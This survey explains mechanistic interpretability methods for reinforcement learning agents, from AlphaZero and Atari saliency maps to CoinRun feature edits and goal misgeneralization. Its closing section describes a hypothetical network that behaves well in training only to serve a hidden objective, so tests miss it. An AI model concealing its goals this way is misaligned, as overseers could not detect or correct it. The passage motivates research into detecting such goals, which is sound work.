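# Mechanistic interpretability of reinforcement learning agents and game-playing systems

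## How agents are trained and how their networks are examined

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying the computations inside it. Much of their work concerns language models. A smaller literature applies the same methods to systems that act, such as programs that play chess and Go, solve mazes and box-pushing puzzles, navigate simulated buildings or control robots. Most of these systems learn by reinforcement learning, which means trial, error and reward, and their designers do not specify which concepts they should form. Researchers examine the networks to find out whether they have learned concepts that people would recognise, whether they represent goals, and whether they plan.

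### States, rewards and value

An agent observes a state (a chess position, say, or the layout of a maze), chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores what happened. The state then changes and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives a probability to each possible action $a$ in state $s$. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return from step $t$ as the sum of the rewards still to come, each shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

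$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

Suppose a mouse's episode in a maze lasts three steps. The first step earns nothing, the second earns a crumb worth 2, and the third earns a piece of cheese worth 10. The return is easiest to calculate backwards. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, it is 10 from the last step, 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 from the second, and 0 + 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 from the first. These are returns for one episode, whereas the value of a state is the expected return, averaged over all the ways the episode might go under the agent's policy. If the mouse takes this route half the time and otherwise ends up in a dead end with nothing, the starting state has a value of 4.95.

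A small $\gamma$ makes an agent short-sighted, and at $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. Board games usually need no discounting because the reward comes once, at the end. The value of a position is then the expected result.

Chess is also convenient because the board shows nearly everything that matters. In a corridor, a robot's camera shows only what is in front of it, and several places may look the same. A common remedy is a recurrent network, whose hidden state carries a summary of past observations from one step to the next.

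Many agents learn with an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy network; the critic is a value network, which predicts the return from each state. After every step, training compares the critic's prediction $V(s)$ with what the step revealed:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the new state. Suppose the critic's estimate for the mouse's second state is 8. The mouse picks up the crumb (2) and reaches a state with an estimate of 10, so $\delta$ = 2 + 9 − 8 = 3. Because the result was better than predicted, training raises the critic's estimate for the earlier state a little and makes the actor more likely to repeat the action. A negative $\delta$ has the opposite effect on both.

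Designers often build the actor and critic as one network with two output heads, though Murphy cites work arguing that the two jobs need different features and should have separate networks. If a researcher finds a concept in the shared layers, it may serve the choice of action, the prediction of value, or neither.

### The AlphaZero loop

Several of the best-studied networks descend from DeepMind's AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. Its network takes in a position $s$ and outputs a list of move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a number $v$, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). Silver and colleagues used the same architecture for all three games but trained a separate copy for each. *Learning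 to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that it is surprising that one design could handle all three.

The network does not pick the moves by itself. That job falls to Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a procedure outside the network that explores move sequences one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree of moves explored so far. At every position on the way it takes the move with the highest score, which in Murphy's notation is

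$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average value that earlier simulations found after move $a$, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N(s)$ is the total number of visits to the position, and $c$ controls how much the search explores. Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times and $c$ is 1. A move with $Q$ = 0.2, $P$ = 0.5 and 60 visits scores 0.2 + 0.5 × 10/61, or about 0.28. Another with $Q$ = 0.1, $P$ = 0.3 and 9 visits scores 0.1 + 0.3 × 10/10 = 0.4, so the search tries it next. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position, runs the network to get $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$, and passes $v$ back up the branch to update the averages and counts.

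Once the simulations are over, the program chooses its move on the basis of the visit counts at the root, and the shares of those visits form a second list of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. AlphaZero plays both sides of the game in this way to the end and records the result $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

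The first term pulls the value towards the actual result of the game. Murphy writes this term with a value computed by the search in place of $z$, which is the game's result in the original. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's visit shares, and the third keeps the parameters small, with a constant $c$ unrelated to the one in the search. If the network gave a move 10% and the search made 60% of its visits to that move, training raises the network's probability for it. The improved network then guides the next round of searches. Silver and colleagues ran this loop for 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each, and in chess the program overtook Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, after four hours.

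The 2016 version of Stockfish evaluated quiet positions using a weighted sum of hand-written features, including king safety, pawn structure and possession of both bishops. Anyone could check whether king safety was included by reading the source code. AlphaZero has no hand-written list of features. If it represents king safety, it learned to do so during training, and researchers have to look for that representation in the network's activations, the numbers it computes for a given position.

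### One forward pass, and the engine around it

In a forward pass, a fixed series of layers transforms a position into $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$. AlphaZero makes many forward passes as it searches. It searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, or nearly five million in a one-minute move, while Stockfish searched 70 million a second. AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish in the 100-game match that Silver and colleagues report. That result depends on both the network and the search, so it does not measure how well the network would choose moves from a single forward pass.

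The same caution applies to claims about looking ahead. The engine looks ahead by construction, since its search tree consists of future moves. Whether the network also looks ahead in a single forward pass is an empirical question, and researchers have to run it with the search switched off to find out. The policy head is trained to predict where a long search will end up, and it could do this well by carrying out some of the search inside the network's layers or by storing a very large number of patterns.

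Reinforcement learning also distinguishes model-based agents, which have an explicit component that predicts how the environment will change, from model-free agents, which do not. AlphaZero as a whole is model-based because its search can use the rules of chess to work out the position after any move (its successor MuZero had to learn a substitute for the rules). A plain actor-critic agent is model-free. These labels describe only what the designers built. During training, a model-free agent's network could in principle still learn to predict the consequences of the agent's actions.

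Three terms need definitions here because researchers use them loosely. Suppose a chess network finds a queen sacrifice that forces mate two moves later.

- It may have a trained reaction: positions with this arrangement of pieces around the king usually called for this move in training, and the network computes nothing about what follows.
- Look-ahead means that the network represents particular future moves, such as the rook move that will give mate, and uses them to choose the present one.
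- Planning asks for more: the network forms candidate sequences of actions, evaluates their consequences and acts on the result.

All of them produce the same brilliant sacrifice, so a score on chess puzzles cannot distinguish them. Murphy also describes background planning, in which an agent practises on imagined experience during training. The interpretability studies mostly look for planning that happens when the agent chooses an action.

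### Probes, and what their success is worth

The usual first step is to ask whether some concept is present in the activations at all. A concept in this sense is any human-defined property that one can compute for every position, such as "the king is in check". Researchers collect many positions, label each with a program that knows the rules, record the activations $h$ of one layer, and train a small model, the probe, to predict the label:

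$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

$W$ and $b$ are the probe's parameters, and $g$ turns the output into a number or a probability. The network stays frozen while the probe is trained. If the probe correctly predicts from layer 10 whether the king is in check, in positions it was not trained on, then layer 10 encodes that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the network computed the concept, because the probe is itself a trained model and may have computed the concept on its own. For example, material balance in chess is a weighted sum of pieces, with nine points for a queen, five for a rook, and so on. A linear probe can compute it perfectly from the raw board, so a perfect score at layer 10 shows only that the layer still encodes the pieces. The obvious control is to train the same probe on the raw input and see how much the network adds.

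A second control uses an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Even random layers combine the squares of the board in thousands of ways, and some of those combinations will happen to help a probe. For example, a probe for "in check" might score 70% on the raw board, 78% on the untrained network and 97% on the trained one, when tested on equal numbers of positions with and without check. Only the 19-point difference between the two networks can be attributed to training.

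In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also recommend comparisons with random representations, along with a test for probes that are too powerful. Hewitt and Liang proposed this test in 2019. It involves training the probe a second time on random labels and subtracting that score from the score on the real labels. A large difference is evidence that the network represents the concept. Such checks matter more for complex probes, because a flexible enough probe can learn to compute the concept from almost any representation. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, since the concept may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

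Even a probe that passes every control doesn't show whether the network uses the information. An early layer may compute that the king is in check, and the result may remain in later layers without affecting the move. Or the probe may have detected something correlated with check, such as an enemy queen near the king. Barez and colleagues say that probing alone does not count as mechanistic interpretability, and they would use it to generate hypotheses. Testing a hypothesis requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the output.

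### Interventions

In activation patching, researchers run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from another input, and let the rest of the computation proceed. For components $S$ and input $x$, Barez and colleagues write the effect as

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]}))$$

where $f$ is the network, $\tilde h_S$ stands for the replacement activations and $M$ is whatever one chooses to measure in the output. Take a position in which a rook can give mate, and a twin of it in which a bishop guards the mating square. The network gives the rook move a probability of 0.9 in the first and 0.05 in the second. Now copy the activations at that one square, in one layer, from the second run into the first. If the probability drops to 0.2, the effect is 0.7, and that square in that layer carried much of what made the difference. Because the twins differ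 in a single piece, there is not much else that could explain the drop.

Ablation is the cruder relative, in which $\tilde h_S$ is zero or the component's average over many inputs. In a Go network one might silence a channel (a grid of activations with one value for each point of the board) that responds to stones on the verge of capture, and see whether the network still plays the move that rescues them. A variant called amnesic probing removes only the direction $w$ that a probe has found:

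$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^{\top} w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

To test whether a chess network uses the concept "the opponent threatens mate", one could delete it from the network's activations and check whether the network assigns less probability to defensive moves. If it does not, the network may still use the concept, because it may store the same information elsewhere. A drop in probability can also be misleading if the deletion damaged other concepts.

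Steering adds a vector $v$ to the network's activation $h$, giving $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector is often the average activation over positions that have a property minus the average over positions that lack it. For example, if a chess network relies on king safety, adding the difference between exposed-king and sheltered-king positions to the activation for a calm position should lower the network's estimate for the player concerned. Such a drop is good evidence that the direction influences the output, but weaker evidence about the normal mechanism, since an artificial push may affect several features at once or act through pathways that are inactive in ordinary positions.

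### Sparse autoencoders

All of these methods except patching and plain ablation start from a concept that somebody thought of beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for the units of description in the activations themselves. The need arises because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, perhaps a pinned knight in one position and a passed pawn in another. An SAE rewrites the activations $h$ as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

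$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}\, z$$

The entries of $z$ give the strength of each feature, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ are the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

so that the reconstruction $\hat h$ stays close to the original while the second term drives most features to zero. With 256 activations per square and a dictionary eight times as large, there would be 2,048 features to draw on, of which a given square might need a few dozen. One of them might turn out to be active only where a knight can attack king and queen together.

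The penalty on $z$ makes features look weaker than they are. A popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each input. Barez and colleagues list more fundamental problems: dictionaries can contain the same feature twice, general features can stop activating because a more specific one has replaced them, and features can change from one training run to the next. One useful check is to feed $\hat h$ back into the network in place of $h$ and measure how much of the network's performance remains. The knight feature's name is a guess based on the positions in which it is active, and the feature needs the same ablations and steering experiments as a direction found by a probe.

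## Atari and Procgen agents: saliency maps, surrogate policies and visualized features

A chess network's input identifies every piece on the board, but a network that plays a video game receives only pixels, with no labels to show which ones are a ball. Games for the Atari 2600 console became the standard test for such networks in 2015, when Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained one design, the deep Q-network (DQN), to play many of them. A DQN is a value network that predicts the return for each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted return. A high score in a game such as Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, did not reveal what on the screen the agent was responding to.

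### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map of the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The early maps for game agents used the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found them hard to read, since a step along the derivative tends to turn a frame into an image that the game would never show. They blurred one patch of the frame at a time instead:

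$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

$I_t$ is the frame at time $t$, $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of it, and $M(i,j)$ is a mask that is strongest at pixel $(i,j)$ and fades with distance. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the result is the original frame with a smudge at one spot. The saliency of that spot for the policy is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

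where $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the last frame smudged, and $\pi_u$ stands for the policy's logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. Suppose a Pong agent's logits for up, down and stay are 2, 0 and 1, and smudging the ball changes them to 1, 1 and 1. The saliency at the ball is then ½ × (1 + 1 + 0) = 1. For the critic's map, the value estimate takes the place of the logits.

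The measure describes the policy slightly inaccurately, because adding the same amount to every logit counts as saliency even though it leaves the action probabilities unchanged. It is also slow to compute. Greydanus and colleagues used 80-by-80-pixel frames and tested every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 forward passes per frame. In *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018) cite this slowness as a drawback and propose building sensitivity to regions into the agent itself.

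The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not reach. While the ball was approaching, the saliency maps highlighted almost nothing except the agent's own paddle, and the ball was barely salient. Since the ball and the opponent move deterministically, Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that beats this particular opponent. From watching it play, they had thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall, the critic's map highlighted the far left of the wall for about 70 frames, starting when the agent began to dig a tunnel there. They described this as a "tunneling mode".

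One of their experiments tested the saliency maps on agents known to rely on hints. They added "hint" pixels to the top of the screen that showed the move an expert agent would make, and trained new agents to imitate the expert. Control agents received random hints. The two kinds of agent looked alike in play, but the maps showed which agents relied on the hints in all three games tested. Of 31 students who watched videos of both kinds playing Breakout, 35.5% chose the control agent as the more robust without the maps, and 58.1% did with them.

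The hint test shows that the method can find pixels an agent depends on. The accounts of the Pong sequence and the tunnel are stronger claims, because they also cover how the agent interprets those pixels.

### A submarine detector

In *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) released trained agents for 55 games and seven learning algorithms, all with the same basic network, and software to display the neurons' activations while an agent plays. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, they used these displays to find a neuron in the third convolutional layer that responded to submarines. To check this, they collected the patches of the screen that activated the neuron most, and these contained submarines. They found no such specialised neuron in networks trained by evolutionary algorithms, which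 change the weights at random and favour the changes that raise the score.

They also synthesized inputs by starting from an artificial image and adjusting its pixels until a chosen neuron responded strongly. This technique gives striking pictures for image classifiers, but the results for Atari agents were mixed. Optimizing for an output neuron of Rainbow, a descendant of the DQN, produced something like a submarine above a seabed, while doing the same for the DQN's outputs produced nothing recognisable.

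Patches and synthesized images show what activates a neuron, but ablation is needed to test whether the submarine neuron changes how the agent steers or shoots.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) based their critique of saliency maps, *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, on the difference between smudging the ball in a frame and moving the ball. They first collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain agents. The papers took the salient regions to be what the agent was focusing on in all 46 claims, went on to explain its behaviour in 40, and gave further experimental evidence for only 3. Some claims could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

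Atrey and colleagues proposed writing each claim in a fixed form: some object is salient, therefore the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They tested three such claims in ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games that let experimenters set any part of the game state.

Atrey and colleagues first tested the Breakout tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise a tunnel and aim at it, the saliency should have followed the tunnel when they shifted the whole wall sideways. Instead, it weakened when they shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern. In the original map, the tunnel was confounded with its location. This is evidence against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel, though it could still have a narrower habit, such as aiming at gaps on one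 side of the wall. Atrey and colleagues trained their own agent, with a different algorithm and no memory, so the result is stronger evidence against inferring such a concept from a saliency map than against what Greydanus and colleagues said about their agent.

The other two claims concerned Amidar, a maze game in the style of Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, randomised it, froze it, or made it count down. All four interventions affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, so the maps were correct in indicating that the agent depended on the score. But the score's saliency stayed almost the same, and its changes correlated only weakly with the changes in reward (coefficients from 0.04 to 0.27), so nobody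 could have used the maps to predict which interventions would hurt the agent.

Lastly, there was no consistent relation between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency over 1,000 frames, and moving enemies nearer or further away had an effect close to zero. This contradicted the impression that nearby enemies were more salient than distant ones, as one would expect of an agent that has learned to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but should not serve as explanations.

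### CoinRun: from objects to edited weights

An Atari game is much the same each time it is played, so an agent can do well by memorising. OpenAI's *The generalization challenge* compares the usual practice of training and testing agents on the same levels to testing an image classifier on its training set. To address this, OpenAI created CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The player runs to the right, avoids buzzsaws, enemies and lava, and collects a coin at the end. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to Procgen, a family of procedurally generated games.

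In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) analyzed an actor-critic agent that plays CoinRun. Its network has five convolutional layers and takes a single frame of 64 by 64 pixels as input. The coin is the only source of reward, so the value output is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level, with a small discount for time.

Most of the analysis concerns the third convolutional layer. Hilton and colleagues wrote the value as $V(x) = F(A(x))$, where $A(x)$ stands for the layer's activations on frame $x$ and $F$ for the rest of the network. They then divided the value among the activations by a method called integrated gradients:

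$$\text{attribution}(x) = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha$$

The method scales the activations up from zero to their actual strength and adds up how much each one changes the value along the way. These contributions sum exactly to $V(x) - F(0)$. If the value is 0.95 and the baseline $F(0)$ is 0.80, they sum to 0.15, perhaps +0.20 at the coin and −0.05 at a buzzsaw. The same formula applied to the logit for a jump would show which objects raise that logit, but Hilton and colleagues concentrated on the value.

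The layer has 32 channels, and many respond to similar things. To reduce them to a few features, Hilton and colleagues collected attributions from several thousand frames in a matrix $X$, with one row for each location in each frame and one column for each channel. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates it as

$$X \approx WH, \qquad W, H \ge 0$$

where $H$ has only a handful of rows. Each row is a direction, or mixture of channels, and $W$ gives the amount of each direction at each location. Because attributions can be negative, they separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them. Factorizing attributions rather than activations favours features that matter to the output over features that are merely active. They named each direction from the patches of real frames that excited it most: coin, buzzsaw, enemy moving left and so on. Synthesized images failed here too, and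 produced only clouds of colour.

They could use these features to trace individual mistakes. In one case, the agent's value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the coin feature had responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background. In another episode, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and hid it. The agent has no memory, so it jumped into the buzzsaw.

To test the features, they edited the network. They removed a feature's direction with the same projection as in amnesic probing, but wrote it permanently into the next layer's weights. Hilton and colleagues ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures:

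| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Without the buzzsaw feature, the agent ran into buzzsaws about 34 times as often and did everything else as well as before. The Atari studies lacked this kind of evidence. Hilton and colleagues had picked the feature for its effect on the predicted value, so the result also connects the value head with behaviour. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies had a less specific effect, since the agent also hit right-moving enemies more often, though enemies in the game can change direction.

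The last row of the table shows that the edit only partly worked. When the buzzsaws are actually invisible, the agent fails 32% of levels because of them, so the edit produced only about 39% of the possible effect. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The attributions can also mislead. If coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, a value function that adds 1% for each behaves much like one that adds 3% for the coin and subtracts 1% for the wall. A reader of the second function's attributions would wrongly conclude that long walls are bad.

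### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features mainly in the third layer, which deals with objects, and CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects. The game has only a few visual patterns, which the early layers seemed to have memorised. This led to the diversity hypothesis, that a network will usually develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as visual patterns or objects, if and only if its training data varies enough at that level. The reasoning is that a network doesn't need to develop general features if it can succeed by memorising, and people can only recognise features that are general.

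To test it, they varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000 and trained two agents for each number. Two of the researchers then judged how many of eight features were interpretable in each agent. The table shows averages over the two agents and, for the features, over the two judges as well.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of judgements |
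|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so training performance does not explain the difference. The overall trend is strong, but between 100 and 1,000 levels the agents generalise better while their features become no easier to interpret. The judgements are also uncertain, because the judges disagreed widely in places, could sometimes guess the number of levels from the shape of the value curve, and stopped once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

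One of their own experiments was evidence against the idea that more varied training images would make synthesized pictures work. They retrained the agent with randomly generated artwork, and it made no noticeable difference. They suggest that diversity may need to be judged by what the task requires, since an agent can still solve such a game with simple visual shortcuts.

Evidence from Atari complicates the "only if" half, because interpretable features have also developed in games without generated levels. Such and colleagues found their submarine neuron in an agent trained on Seaquest. In *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a small DQN for Ms. Pac-Man. People could interpret a number of these features, though many others never activated. Seaquest could be called diverse at the level of objects,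 since submarines appear in so many positions, but without an independent measure of diversity, any counterexample could be explained away in the same way.

If the hypothesis holds, it should affect how researchers choose their test cases. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines attention and representations in five CoinRun agents trained on only 10 levels, while the smallest number in the table is 100. Diverse training levels also don't guarantee that an agent learns the right goal. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, CoinRun agents still ran to the end of the level.

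### Making the game easier

Another test changes the game's rules without altering the network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) starts from Pong, where the built-in opponent moves its paddle up or down toward the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues had shown in 2024 that agents use the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is, and play worse when that paddle disappears or behaves differently. Saliency maps of Pong agents can look reassuring despite this reliance, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

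Blüml and colleagues built HackAtari, which edits the console's memory while a game runs and offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. In the Pong variation, the opponent stands still whenever the ball moves towards the agent. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars stop. Most of the variations make the game easier by design. An agent may fail at a harder game because of the added difficulty, but an agent that understood Freeway should have no trouble crossing the road when the cars have stopped.

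They tested agents from several algorithms on 17 games, with 30 episodes per game for each agent. The paper gives the number of variations as 30 in one place and 32 in another. Every kind of agent did significantly worse on the variations overall. IMPALA, the best pixel-based agent, stayed above expert human level on average but lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games used in a comparison with people. For that comparison, volunteers (the paper gives both 128 and 134) each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. Human scores rose on 13 games and fell slightly on Bank Heist and clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changes the maze. Because the variation always came last, practice may explain some of the human gains, but it hardly explains the gap between people and agents.

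The results show that the agents depend on features of the game that a person would not need. They are weaker evidence about which features these are, or whether "shortcut" is the right word in each case. The Pong variation changes one suspected cue and leaves the ball alone, so a drop in performance is evidence that the agent relied on that cue. The test with stationary cars is harder to interpret because no agent saw a stationary car in training. A network could represent cars sensibly and still act poorly when they stopped moving.

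Blüml and colleagues write that altering the environment is the only way to expose such shortcuts explicitly, but the CoinRun edits suggest that changing the agent's internal activations could also work. A researcher could look for a feature that tracks the opponent's paddle, replace its activations with those from a frame where the paddle is elsewhere, and see whether the agent moves to the wrong place.

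### Surrogates and other explanations

Explainable reinforcement learning is a wider field than mechanistic interpretability, and much of it does not involve examining the network's internals. The Pong agent that follows its opponent is a useful test of what each approach can find.

Distillation trains a readable model to imitate the agent. In VIPER (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), that model is a decision tree. The tree plays the game, the original agent supplies the action it would have taken in every state the tree reaches, and the algorithm fits a new tree to all the examples collected so far, giving more weight to states where a mistake would do more harm. For Pong, the tree would need the positions of the objects as its input, and one of its branches might read "if the opponent's paddle is above mine, move up". Such a tree shows what simple rule would reproduce the agent's play.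 Researchers can test its faithfulness by counting how often the tree and the agent choose the same action, and by comparing their scores. This check is weak in ordinary Pong because the opponent follows the ball, so a tree that uses the ball's position and one that uses the opponent's would agree with the agent almost equally often. A mechanistic study could determine which of the two the network computes, but it takes far more work and would not produce a policy simple enough to verify exhaustively, as a small tree is.

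Making the agent itself readable avoids the gap between agent and surrogate. Verma and colleagues (2018) expressed policies as short programs in a special-purpose language. A concept-bottleneck agent first converts the screen into named quantities, such as the distance between ball and paddle, and chooses its action from those alone. The policy is its own explanation, so one only has to check that the named quantities are accurate. Such agents can still learn shortcuts. Delfosse and colleagues found the reliance on the opponent in symbolic agents too, but a rule that uses the opponent's paddle is easy to spot and remove. In the tests by Blüml and colleagues, concept-bottleneck agents built on decision trees had the smallest overall drop in performance, about 20%. Changes of colour had little effect on agents that work with objects, but these agents still failed under most changes to the gameplay.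 Somebody also has to supply the object detector and the concepts for each game. Mechanistic work adds little to understanding the tree, and is useful mainly if the detector is a neural network.

Reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis and colleagues applied to explanation in 2019, asks what the agent stands to gain from an action. It splits the predicted return into one part for each kind of reward:

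$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

In Pong, the parts could be points won and points lost. Suppose moving up has parts of 0.6 and −0.2, and staying put has 0.3 and −0.1. Moving up totals 0.4 and staying put totals 0.2, so the agent moves up because the better chance of winning the point outweighs the greater risk of losing it. If the agent acts on the sum, this explanation of its choice is exact, and researchers can check each part against the points that follow. The explanation doesn't show how the agent arrives at the numbers, so an agent that tracks the ball and one that tracks the opponent could produce identical values. Attribution of the kind Hilton and colleagues used could trace each part to objects on the screen.

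A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the agent to act otherwise. Olson and colleagues (2019) trained a generative network to produce altered Atari frames that lead the agent to take another action. Running the agent on the altered frame confirms that the action changes. But the frame may be impossible in the game or may change several things at once. For example, a generator trained on ordinary Pong might well move the ball and the opponent together. Setting the game state directly, as in ToyBox or HackAtari, avoids these problems.

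Pairs of frames that differ in one respect and lead to different actions are also useful for activation patching, and Neel Nanda recommends starting with them in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability. One of the problems is to fully explain an agent for an Atari game such as Pong. Nanda suggests dividing a Pong network into a part that extracts the positions and velocities of the objects, a part that computes what to do, and a part that turns the result into an action. Nanda also proposes training a surrogate network to copy the agent's outputs, working out how the copy functions, and then looking for the same circuits in the original. Nanda guesses that the copy would be cleaner, because reinforcement learning leaves behind mechanisms that were useful only early in training.

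## A maze-solving agent and where it represents its goal

On ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that has learned to collect coins behaves exactly like one that has learned to run to the right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, told the two apart by testing a trained agent on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) shows an agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

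Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than the intended goal. In a failure of capability, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck. To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. One treats the policy as pursuing some reward function $R$, and the other treats it as a device that follows some fixed rule $d$:

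$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau|R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau|d)\,\eta(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ are the prior probabilities of the reward functions and the rules. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward on the new levels is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old location had a negative log-probability of 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device, which favours the agent explanation by a factor of about eight million. A policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere had values of 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, which favours the device explanation. The sums are intractable for a game like CoinRun, so there an observer has to judge whether the behaviour looks competent.

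The failure is easy to prevent once someone knows which goals the training levels need to distinguish. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

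The actor and the critic learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic gave much higher values at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's value typically peaked just in front of the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the actor continued through the wall all 114 times it got there. Inferring the agent's goal from its critic would therefore have led to a wrong prediction of its behavior.

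### Why researchers look for goals in small agents

Much of the interest in such failures comes from an argument about learned optimization that Hubinger and colleagues made in 2019. Training adjusts a network according to how well it behaves, and one way to behave well in many different situations is to search through possible actions, score them against some objective and take the best. Hubinger and colleagues call this mesa-optimization when a network learns to do it internally. The internal objective need not be the reward, because training cannot distinguish between objectives that favour the same actions on every training level. Training may settle on whichever objective is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected people for the number of their descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

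In a new situation, a capable network of this kind would skilfully pursue the wrong objective. It might also behave well in training only because doing so served that objective, and then no test of its behaviour in training would reveal the wrong objective. This is the main reason researchers try to identify a network's goals from its internal workings.

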